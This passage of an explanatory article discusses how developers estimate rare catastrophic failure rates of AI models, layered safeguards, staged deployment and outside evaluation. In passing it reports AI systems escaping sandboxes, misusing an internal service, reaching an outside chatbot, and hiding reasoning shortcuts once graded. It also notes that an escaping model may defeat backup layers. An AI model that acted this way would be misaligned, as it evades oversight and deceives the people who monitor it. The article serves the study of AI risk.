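With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and it generally needed 10–20 times fewer samples than simple counting.

Sampling from an altered model can give badly wrong estimates if that model fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Suppose the original model also has a second kind of failure, with a probability of one in 100,000, which the alteration makes no more common. A thousand samples will miss it 99% of the time, and the estimate will be 11 times too low. In the other 1% of cases, the estimate will be about 90 times too high, because a single reply has a weight of one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and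 concentrate on partly written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure.

These methods can find risks that ordinary testing would miss, but checking their most extreme estimates by counting failures would take billions of samples. They also need a judge that recognises the failure, which is easier when the failure is a recipe for chlorine gas than when it is subtle sabotage in a long coding task.

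### How developers use deployment records

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's progress into research, use by employees and public release. A safety review precedes each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞. Before employees can use a model outside its sandbox, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour by replaying records from its coding assistant. Before releasing its most capable models, it reviews the alerts from employees' use. The record from each stage helps to justify the next, as in the staged roll-out of a driverless fleet.

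However, the decision rests on a different kind of standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the risks of highly capable models to be "sufficiently minimized" before release, which is not a failure rate. The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion sets how severe an incident must be, but not how often one may happen. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, but treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because more capable models bring new kinds of complexity. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies set out when to evaluate models, including after deployment.

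Developers could set a numerical target for catastrophic failures, but they couldn't test it directly. One catastrophe in 1,000 years, at a billion conversations a day, is a rate of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ per conversation. Developers would have to calculate the rate from parts they can test, as aircraft manufacturers do. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting its access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If each layer failed independently once in 1,000 times, all four would fail together once in a trillion.

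But independence is very doubtful. A model that tries to escape has already defeated the first layer, and it may then work against the others, as happened in the July breach. Aircraft fault trees do not have to account for a failed component deliberately undermining its backup.

Outside evaluators have much less evidence because user conversations are private. OpenAI tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations, instead. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, so WildChat is good enough for a rough check on common failures. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a further step, in which METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. In September 2026, the company also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*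 and six reports of misbehaviour from the previous six months, but these cases were selected, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate.

### Is staged deployment good evidence?

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers have to learn from limited, closely monitored use. Its main example is a long-running model that the company suspended access to after employees' use revealed failures the tests had missed. The company turned those failures into new tests, added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, and then restored access. Several weeks later, it had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

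Detection seems to have improved too. In July, OpenAI began its security response the day after the internal service that the agents were misusing stopped working. In September, monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot, although stopping the job took two and a half hours. This is evidence of progress on failures that recur and leave traces.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the opposite view. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he warns that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". His warning is worth taking seriously for statistical reasons. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so success there is weak evidence about failures with other causes. Patching can also make failures harder to see. In the Google training run, for example,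 grading a model's written reasoning led it to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

The disagreement depends largely on whether severe failures have the same causes as mild ones. If they do, a developer should see many small incidents before a disaster, much as regulators see thousands of single-engine shutdowns for every double one. If a severe failure needs a rare opportunity, or a model that waits for one, small incidents may not come first. The events of 2026 give some support to the first possibility. A model had already broken out of a sandbox to post its results before the Hugging Face breach came to light, although that warning did not prevent the breach.
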